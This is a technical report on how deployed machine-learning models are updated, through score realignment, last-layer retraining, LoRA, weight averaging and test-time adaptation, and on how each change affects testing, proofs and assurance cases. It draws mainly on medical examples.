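# Adapting trained models with little data or by hand, and what each change does to assurance

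## Why deployed models are changed and what assurance depends on

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as a score for how likely the image is to show cancer. Its makers choose a general form, now usually a neural network, rather than writing its rules by hand. This form has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them by running examples with known answers through the model, measuring the error, adjusting the weights to reduce it, and repeating this many times. After training, the weights determine what the model does with any input. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

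Developers test a model before release and sometimes prove that it has certain properties. They then change it by retraining part of it on new cases, letting it adjust to incoming data, overwriting a single fact or having a person correct its mistakes. In this report, an update is any such change to a model's weights or parts after its first tests. The earlier evidence describes the old version and may not hold for the new one. This is a problem for assurance, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines as the process of justifying a claim that a system will avoid certain harmful behaviours or show them only very rarely.

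### A hospital replaces its scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a model to help read mammograms and then buys a new scanner. The model is unchanged, but its inputs now look slightly different. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such a change in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They set the model's alarm threshold, the score above which it flags a case, on images from one make of scanner, then ran the model on images from three other makes. It still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, but its scores had shifted as a group, so the old threshold no longer gave the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. On the worst of the three scanners, Youden's index (the share of cancers flagged plus the share of healthy cases passed, minus one) was 0.295, and it rose to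 0.651 after the researchers realigned the scores to the original distribution. On the other two makes the index hardly changed, although the balance had shifted there too. A simulated software update that only sharpened the images also upset the balance.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, trace it to several causes. The training data may never have represented the place of use, a sensor may fail, an adversary may tamper with the inputs, or the world may change. They consider this last cause especially troublesome when people change their behaviour in response to the model.

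Realigning the scores took as few as 250 new cases, needed no diagnoses for them and did not change the network's weights. It still counts as an update because it changes the part of the system that turns a score into an alarm.

### Reasons to update, and the price of standing still

Developers may change a model to use new data or to fix faults, which can surface late. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after approval. The most frequently reported problems concerned how people used the devices, followed closely by software and output problems, so not all of the recalls were due to faults in a model.

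The Epic Sepsis Model is a clearer case of a faulty model being repaired. It warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside evaluations found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others. One suspected cause was that it used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors tend to order those once they already suspect an infection. Epic released a replacement in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a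 random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold tested in one hospital could be badly wrong in the next. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running the old version.

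Requirements change as well. Ashmore and colleagues mention new laws and new operating conditions. Makers also expand a product's intended use. One maker extended a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows.

Leaving a model unchanged can also make it less accurate over time. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five years of use of a model that forecasts how many children arriving at a Perth emergency department will need a bed. Without retraining, the model's average daily error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, in a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from that department. Its AUC fell less sharply, from 0.852 to 0.799. Weekly retraining reduced the 2024 error to 1.78 beds, and monthly retraining did about as well over the whole period.

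Distribution shift can also occur within weeks. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives distribution shift as a possible cause, but also notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward short of resources. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a theoretical argument for repair, a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet of systems significantly safer in the long run, even when some fixes are imperfect.

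Deployed models do not inevitably degrade, however. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the much-quoted figure of 91% of models degrading over time comes from 128 pairings of models with datasets across several fields, and does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The same review recommends retraining only after someone has found the cause of a decline. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* likewise found that decay was not inevitable, though stability could not be assumed. It also found that a flexible refit could do worse when the new data held too few cases to support it.

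Updating a model for one site can also make it worse at another. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained a model on chest X-rays from each of three hospitals to spot collapsed lungs, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 cases from another of the three. The model from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland had an AUC of only 0.645 at a Boston hospital. Fine-tuning on Boston cases raised that to 0.883 but cut its AUC on its home hospital's images from 0.835 to 0.691. This is called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Across all six pairings, AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital and fell by an average of 0.176 at the old one. That is a good trade for a hospital that wants its own local copy but a bad one for a maker that ships one model to both hospitals, at least with this method, which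 changed every weight and used fixed training settings.

### Why makers avoid starting again

The cleanest way to update a model would be to train a new one from scratch on the old and new data together, then assess it as a new product. Whether anyone can afford this depends on the model. The Perth model takes about five minutes to retrain on four H100 processors, a common AI chip. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training the open language model Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including about 47 days of pretraining, the long first stage on general text. Pretraining alone used roughly three million times the processor time of the Perth retrain. The cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

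Others could not retrain from scratch even with the money, because they lack the original code or data. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and several leading laboratories no longer disclose even the size of their datasets. In medicine, even a model's makers may lack access to the original data. Hospitals often cannot store or revisit past patients' data, as *UniPrompt-CL* (2025) notes, and *MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy rules that stop institutions from pooling their records. Wu and colleagues also cite the cost of labelling new cases and of taking a changed device through regulatory review. They found that the makers of only six out of 416 devices reported retraining on new data.

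So in practice people who need to change a large model usually start from the weights they have and alter those.

### What a test, a proof and an assurance case rest on

Write θ for the list of all the weights in a model and f_θ(x) for its output on an input x. An update adds a list of changes u, with a zero for every weight it leaves alone, and the new version is

θ′ = θ + u.

Every result about the old version is a statement about the function f_θ. The new version computes a different function, f_θ′, and nothing in logic carries a statement from one to the other. That takes a further premise, such as a limit on how far u can move the outputs. (When Epic replaced a logistic regression with a set of decision trees, θ and θ′ were not even lists of the same kind, and the old results had still less to say about the new model.)

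The most common evidence is a count of the model's errors on a sample of inputs with known answers. This gives a statistical estimate that is good for inputs resembling the sample but weak for rare and serious failures. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without failure, and its assessors had no prior view of its failure rate, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that it also passes the next n trials is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same even-odds rule to show that testing alone could never establish the failure rate expected of critical aircraft systems, about one in a billion hours, because it would take around 115,000 years. Knowledge of the design can support a much longer forecast. If examining how engineers built the system justifies 95% confidence that it contains no faults, n failure-free hours support a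 forecast of about 10n more. Both methods assume that the future will be like the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates among the things that can break this assumption. After an update, the count of trials on θ′ restarts from zero unless someone can argue that the old trials still apply to it.

Verification goes further than sampling. It is a mathematical proof that a property, meaning a precise statement about the model's behaviour, holds for every input in a stated set X:

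for all x in X, f_θ(x) lies in S,

where S is the set of acceptable outputs. Take a mammogram that the model rightly flags and let every pixel vary in brightness by up to 1%. Nobody could test all the resulting images, but a proof can cover them by tracking the range of values that each layer of the network can produce, and so show that the final score never drops below the alarm threshold. The weights enter this calculation as numbers. Change them and the calculation is about another network. Even for the original network, the proof is silent on images outside X, which may include everything from the new scanner. Ashmore and colleagues, who use "verification" for testing as well and call the mathematical kind formal verification, found that the existing formal methods did little to take account of the context in which a model works.

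An assurance case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the model is safe as a second reader in one hospital's screening programme. Narrower claims support the top claim and are backed by test results and perhaps proofs. The case also depends on assumptions about use, such as that the images come from the type of scanner used in the tests and that a radiologist also reads every case. The new scanner breaks one of these assumptions even though θ stays the same. Fine-tuning adapts the model to the new scanner but changes θ, so the tests and proofs about the old θ no longer directly support the case. How much to redo depends on the change. For laboratories that scan tissue slides, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as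 a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation, but allows that a limited equivalence check may be enough for a replacement of the same model.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone now understands the inside of a learned model well enough to assure it directly. They would rather surround it with simpler components, or guards, that catch its errors. If they are right, updates are somewhat less alarming, because evidence about a guard with no learned parts does not depend on θ. That evidence remains valid after an update as long as the argument for the guard does not rely on assumptions about how often, or in what way, the model errs.

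### Small changes with large effects

It would be convenient if a small u guaranteed a small change in behaviour. For a network with smooth outputs and a small enough u,

f_θ′(x) ≈ f_θ(x) + ∇f_θ(x) · u,

where ∇f_θ(x) lists how sensitive the output on x is to each weight. The last term multiplies each change by the matching sensitivity and adds up the results, so a tiny change to a very sensitive weight can outweigh large changes elsewhere. A toy model with two weights is enough to see it. Let f(x) = w₁w₂x, with w₁ = 1,000 and w₂ = 0.001, so that the output equals the input. Add 0.001 to w₂ and the output doubles, for every x except zero. Thresholds add a further problem, because a case that scores 0.49 against a threshold of 0.5 needs only a slight push to become an alarm.

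The same thing happens in real models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) examined two versions of a code-writing model that training had pushed towards different ends of a trade-off. The weights differed by similar amounts in nearly all of the model's 64 layers. Yet when the researchers swapped layers between versions, swapping the middle half transferred the whole shift in behaviour, while swapping the first and last quarters made almost no difference. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got a language model with 8 billion weights to 91% on a test of school mathematics by training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. A fixed pattern spreads those numbers over many weights, so u changed many weights even though, given that pattern, 26 bytes are enough to describe it.

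An update to a few weights can still affect many inputs, because a network generally uses the same weights for everything it processes. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a handful of individual weights to zero in the language model OLMo-7B. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. On a multiple-choice science test the same damaged model fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a maker who relied on that test would have seen a moderate loss in a model that could barely predict text. In the smaller OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest internal signals on each of 1,000 text samples. In five other models, however, zeroing weights chosen only by their size did no measurable damage.

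Which weights an update changes can matter more than how many. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in one kind of layer in OLMo-1B, accuracy on a science test fell from about 61% to 26%, close to guessing among four answers. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from about 61% to 64%.

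## Retraining a small part of a model on few examples

The simplest part of a network to retrain is its last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, which might respond to an edge, a texture or the shape of a wing. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score:

f(x) = v · g(x),

where g(x) is the list of features and v holds the last layer's weights. Last-layer retraining freezes g, discards v and fits a new v to new cases. A computer has to work out each case's features only once, and what remains is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes minutes even on a million images.

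### Retraining the last layer

This method suits a model that has learned the right features but gives too much weight to misleading ones. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matched the bird, so a model could score well by relying on the background. The rarest combination of bird and background appeared in 56 of the 4,795 training images.

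The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way, then fitted a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers of all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method had a similar effect on a model that classified hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 1% of the data. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and its average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. In a release test that measured only average accuracy, both retrained models would have looked worse than the originals.

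Another experiment explains why so little retraining was enough. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds that always appeared against the matching background. It scored 38.4% on its worst group, but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it could already recognise the birds.

A new last layer cannot use features that the network never learned. The right features were hard to recover when the misleading cue had matched the answer in every training image and was also much simpler than the true cue. In one example, the misleading cue was a handwritten digit placed above a photograph of a car or truck. Some biases also lie partly in earlier layers. Image models tend to classify by texture, whereas people classify by shape. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34%. Training the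 whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the leading approach to this kind of problem. Some earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which would have meant the method needed little extra work. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of both datasets while holding their sizes constant. They found significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. So someone has to know what the misleading cue is, or have a workable proxy for it, and collect cases that break the pattern. This is harder with hospital data than with a benchmark made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. On medical data,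 Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Freezing the features can also protect accuracy on inputs unlike the new training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training only the last layer with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Each of their ten image benchmarks had one test set similar to the training images and another that differed from them, for example sketches instead of photographs. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on the similar images (85% against 83%) but lower average accuracy on the different ones (59% against 66%).

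Their explanation is feature distortion, which a model with a single feature can illustrate. Suppose each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained network already has the ideal feature g(x) = x₁ + x₂. The last layer multiplies this feature by a weight v. In every new training case, x₂ is zero. Training only the last layer gives v = 1, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and adjusts v and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 0.79 and g(x) ≈ 1.27x₁ + x₂. The model fits every training case, since 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1, but it now computes about x₁ + 0.79x₂, so its answer is about 21% too low when x₁ is zero. This happens because training only on cases where x₂ is zero can't change the coefficient of x₂ in g to make up for the lower v.

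Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks and showed that stopping the training early does not avoid the problem. Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v would already equal 1 when the second stage began, so no weights would need to change. On the ten benchmarks, the two-stage method beat full fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on shifted ones. The warning applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With poorer features or a slight shift, full fine-tuning could do better than training the last layer alone, even on the shifted images.

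### Choosing which layers to retrain

Sometimes the early layers are the right ones to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, took image models trained on one dataset and fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled images from another, keeping all other layers frozen. In every setting, at least one block did better than full fine-tuning, but the best block depended on the shift. The first block worked best for blurred or noisy images, where the raw input had changed. A middle block worked best when the categories stayed the same but included new subtypes, such as different kinds of vegetables. The last layer worked best when the relation between features and answers had changed, as in Waterbirds.

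Two of the datasets came from real use. One has tissue slides from different hospitals, and the other has satellite images of buildings and land from different regions and years. Lee and colleagues measured these accuracies on the new data:

| Part retrained | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Every layer | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
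| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

The best choice for the slides was almost useless for the satellite images, and vice versa. Slides from different hospitals differ mainly in lighting and preparation, so a correction near the input makes sense. Mammograms from a new scanner differ from the old ones in much the same way.

On artificially corrupted images, retraining the early layers helped with as little as one labelled image per class. The researchers also used held-out labelled images from the new distribution to choose the training settings, so the method required more data than that figure suggests. The advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew. The researchers also tried choosing layers automatically, based on how strongly training on the new examples would change each layer's weights. This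 could beat full fine-tuning but not the best choice by hand, so a developer still has to identify the kind of shift or test several options.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021, avoids the choice by making a restricted change throughout the network. It freezes each large matrix of weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has a matrix W of 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 update adds two smaller matrices, A with 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B with 4,096 rows of 8. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W. For an input h, the layer computes Wh + B(Ah). A condenses the 4,096 input numbers into 8, and B spreads those 8 over the 4,096 outputs. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts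 A and B, together called an adapter, and leaves W unchanged.

The 0.39% counts only the trained numbers. Adding BA to W changes nearly all of the 16.8 million weights, because BA is a full-sized matrix that generally contains no zeros. For a whole language model with about 7 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports about 2.5 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

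*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights have low rank. The evidence is mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. LoRA may therefore reach an accuracy similar to full fine-tuning's by changing the weights differently, and its errors may differ too.

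### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

For several years, studies disagreed about how much accuracy LoRA loses compared with full fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement came from training settings, especially the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen language models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that it adapted all layers and used a learning rate about ten times as high.

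Thinking Machines also found that LoRA learned more slowly once a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In some settings, averaging each training step over many examples hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. The original LoRA paper had recommended applying it only to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, but LoRA did worse that way. Adapter size did not explain this, because an attention-only adapter with 250 million trained numbers did worse than one with 240 million in the other main layers.

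In reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward, a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines offers an explanation from information theory. If each attempt gives about one bit of information (whether it was right or wrong), 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers, which is ample room to store that information.

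Work from 2026 mostly supports this picture but finds a small, consistent gap in supervised training, where the model imitates given answers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine models on four companies' tasks with 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning had the same or lower prediction error in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When a judge model graded the answers on the companies' own criteria, LoRA did as well or better. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, not ten times, so a developer cannot safely copy the ratio from one project to another. At the highest rate they tried, some LoRA runs ended up worse than the original model.

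Alderete and colleagues found the same sensitivity to learning rate in small models trained to flag unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. For one of the two model types, they then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method, and the gap closed. Both methods had a more serious weakness in wrongly flagging harmless prompts that looked harmful. The trained models flagged 27–66% of these prompts, compared with 2–3% for a much larger general model, although they beat that model on prompts like those in their training data.

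Results for image models are similar but less precise. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* found no distinguishable difference between adapting 0.26% of an image model's weights and updating all of them. But with three runs per method, the estimated difference was 0.018 with an uncertainty of 0.060, so either method could be better.

Methods that perform equally well on average can also differ on particular kinds of case. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the error on individual examples in a language task. Full fine-tuning reduced the error on all kinds of example, but LoRA increased it on those whose labels people disagreed about, possibly because the adapter's limited capacity was used up on the clear cases. In medicine, doctors may most want help with the disputed cases.

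LoRA also has a reputation for preserving a model's earlier abilities. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence for this, but in tests by O'Neill and colleagues, both methods weakened general instruction-following by similar amounts.

### How few examples are enough

The number of examples needed depends mainly on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned every weight of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model reached human-level accuracy on some tasks with a few dozen examples, but on others it barely improved at first and needed thousands. Its accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict which tasks would need more.

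Je and Raffel therefore looked for a cheap way to forecast how much data a task needs. They took 32 labelled examples about which the model was unsure and calculated the direction in which each would push the weights. A few examples can stand in for many if these directions agree, but the task probably needs more data if they conflict. The method predicted the average height of a task's learning curve between untrained and best performance, with an error of 8.6%. To find the unsure cases, they ran the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled inputs, which adds little cost when labels are the main expense.

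The training method also matters. Morris and colleagues raised a model's score from 76% to 91% by updating 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% by training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked answers. One of their tables uses a baseline from other researchers that has the same model starting at 88.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also cite work in which 1,000 examples were enough to teach reasoning by imitation, and a case where reinforcement learning succeeded with one example. Such results probably depend on abilities the model already had. More data can still help. O'Neill and colleagues tripled their training sets from 5,000 to 15,000 examples and cut prediction error by about 20% on one task and 8% on another.

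Checking an update can take more cases than making it. A model that errs on 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting 299 in a row right. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% therefore needs 299 fresh cases with no errors, even if 50 were enough for the retraining.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also soften an update after training. With θ for the old weights and θ′ = θ + u for the new ones, they can choose a number α between 0 and 1 and use

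θ_α = (1 − α)θ + αθ′ = θ + αu.

At α = 0 this is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the new one. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues proposed this kind of averaging for large image models, to recover accuracy that fine-tuning had lost on shifted data. A lower α generally keeps more of the old behaviour and less of the adaptation, although an intermediate value sometimes performs better than either model. The result is still one model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run.

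If two versions of a model differ only in their last layer, they have the same features, so averaging their weights gives exactly the average of their scores. Kirichenko and colleagues combined ten last layers this way, each fitted to a different balanced sample.

That rule does not hold deeper in a network. In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the settings (1,000, 0.001) and (0.001, 1,000) both return the input unchanged, but their average, about (500, 500), multiplies it by 250,000. A fine-tuned model normally stays much closer to its starting point than these two settings are to each other, which makes such a failure less likely. Still, each intermediate value of α gives a different model, and its behavior is not established by the original and fine-tuned models both passing their tests.

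### What a small update does and does not guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that the maker can undo the change. LoRA leaves W untouched, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Thinking Machines notes that one server can hold many adapters for the same model, which makes switching quick. If the maker has merged BA into W, subtracting it may leave rounding errors, so it is safer to keep the original checkpoint. It is also safer to keep a copy of the old last layer when retraining that layer. Restoring the weights does not undo decisions the updated model has already made.

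A maker can also identify which parts have not changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning experiment in which LoRA moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the first and last layers identical to the original. The identical last layer gives only limited reassurance, because it now receives different inputs from the layers before it.

Retraining only the last layer changes the score by exactly (v′ − v) · g(x), where v is the old last layer, v′ is the new one, and g(x) is the vector of features. If the range of the features is known, we can calculate how far the score might move, which makes proofs about such updates comparatively easy.

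LoRA has no comparable limit. Its rank restricts how many independent patterns the change can contain, but not how large the change is. Doubling every number in B, for example, doubles the change without adding any trained numbers. A low-rank change can also do severe damage. Setting one weight in a matrix to zero is a rank-1 change, so a rank-8 update can zero any eight weights. Subramanian and colleagues ruined OLMo-7B's ability to predict text by zeroing a handful of weights.

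## Adapting a model while it is in use

Retraining a last layer or an adapter usually requires labelled examples. A hospital with a new scanner has plenty of new images but no labels for them at first, because biopsies and follow-up take time. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs like these to change a model's weights during use.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a standard scale. For each feature x, such a layer computes

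x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the scale γ and shift β are weights set in training. A deployed network normally uses the μ and σ of its training data. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, features that respond to brightness shift too, and subtracting the old mean no longer centres them. The simplest remedy is to discard the stored μ and σ and compute new ones from each batch of incoming images.

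*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested this on small photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. At the most severe level of damage, the method cut the error rate over 100 categories from 67.2% to 42.6%.

The drawback is that the model's answer for one image now depends on the others in its batch. It could flag a mammogram in one batch and pass the same mammogram in another, although no trained weight has changed. Small batches also give poor estimates of μ and σ. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a model trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of picture: 54.7% with the stored statistics, 54.4% with statistics from batches of 64, and 49.6% with batches of ten.

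### Making predictions more certain

Tent, the method that gave Wang and colleagues' paper its name, also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of a typical network's weights. It has no right answers to train towards, so it reduces the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. For each batch, Tent recomputes μ and σ, outputs the predictions, calculates how their entropy depends on γ and β, and takes one small step that lowers it. The new γ and β apply from the next batch onwards.

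This can work because confident predictions are more often right. On ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs in 1,000 categories, Wang and colleagues measured error rates of 44.0% with Tent and 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone.

But the entropy formula does not include the correct answer. Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Moving them to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 (using natural logarithms), whether or not the favoured class is correct. Tent therefore tends to help a model that is mostly right and can harm one that is mostly wrong. When Wang and colleagues took a model trained on photographed house numbers and applied it to handwritten digits, Tent cut its error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they applied a model trained on handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also brought no improvement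 on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original data collection, where the shift was natural and of an unknown kind.

### How a model collapses to one answer

A model that gives the same answer to every input with complete certainty has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. Tent adjusts weights that all the images in a batch share, so it can't push each prediction to its own extreme. This makes the same-answer outcome harder to reach but still possible.

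Suppose a model gives two mammograms probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of being healthy, so it flags the second. Its only adjustable weight multiplies the odds of "healthy" by the same factor for every image. A factor of 6 raises the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.80, and the total entropy falls from 1.00 to 0.59. The model now flags neither image. Small steps that lower the entropy increase the factor from the start, because the first image's entropy falls by more than the second's rises at first. The model is then already biased towards "healthy" when it adapts to the next batch, and further steps can increase the bias.

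Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, report that entropy minimisation often makes a model collapse, so that it predicts one class for all images. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) analyses a simplified two-class model and links collapse to errors that stay frequent for long enough, for example because the shift is severe or each batch contains too few kinds of case. Average accuracy would be a poor way to detect collapse in breast screening, because if 99% of the women are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but misses every cancer.

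### Long runs and periodic resets

Early tests restarted the model for each kind of image damage, so they could not show what happens over months of use. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with runs of 7.5 million images, in which one kind of damage gradually changes into another while the difficulty stays constant. A method counted as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model. For comparison, the paper added a deliberately crude method, also called RDumb, which minimises entropy but restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

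The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods, alongside results from an older benchmark of 750,000 images. ETA refines Tent by skipping uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. CoTTA trains the model to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself and restores a random 0.1% of the weights at each step.

| Method | Older, shorter test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
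|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

A developer who had only the shorter test would have preferred ETA to EATA, but ETA collapsed on the medium and hard runs. Recomputing the statistics never collapsed in these runs, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. EATA was the only earlier method that updates the model by training and avoided collapse in all the runs, but only on this type of network. On a vision transformer, a newer type, its accuracy on the medium runs was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model.

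Resetting a model loses little because it adapts again quickly. Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. They also looked for warning signs and found that the weights grew during entropy minimisation, but grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to be a useful alarm.

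### Alternatives to a fixed schedule

A full reset also discards useful adaptation. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports repeated drops in accuracy under RDumb, one of them from 36.9% to 34.0%. Its alternative tracks how far the predictions concentrate on a few classes and triggers a reset when this rises above its running average. It resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is further above average. On Press and colleagues' hard runs, fixed resets added to the same underlying method reached 15.4% accuracy and the alternative reached 22.2%, which still left almost four in five answers wrong. On the easy runs the gain was less than 2 percentage points.

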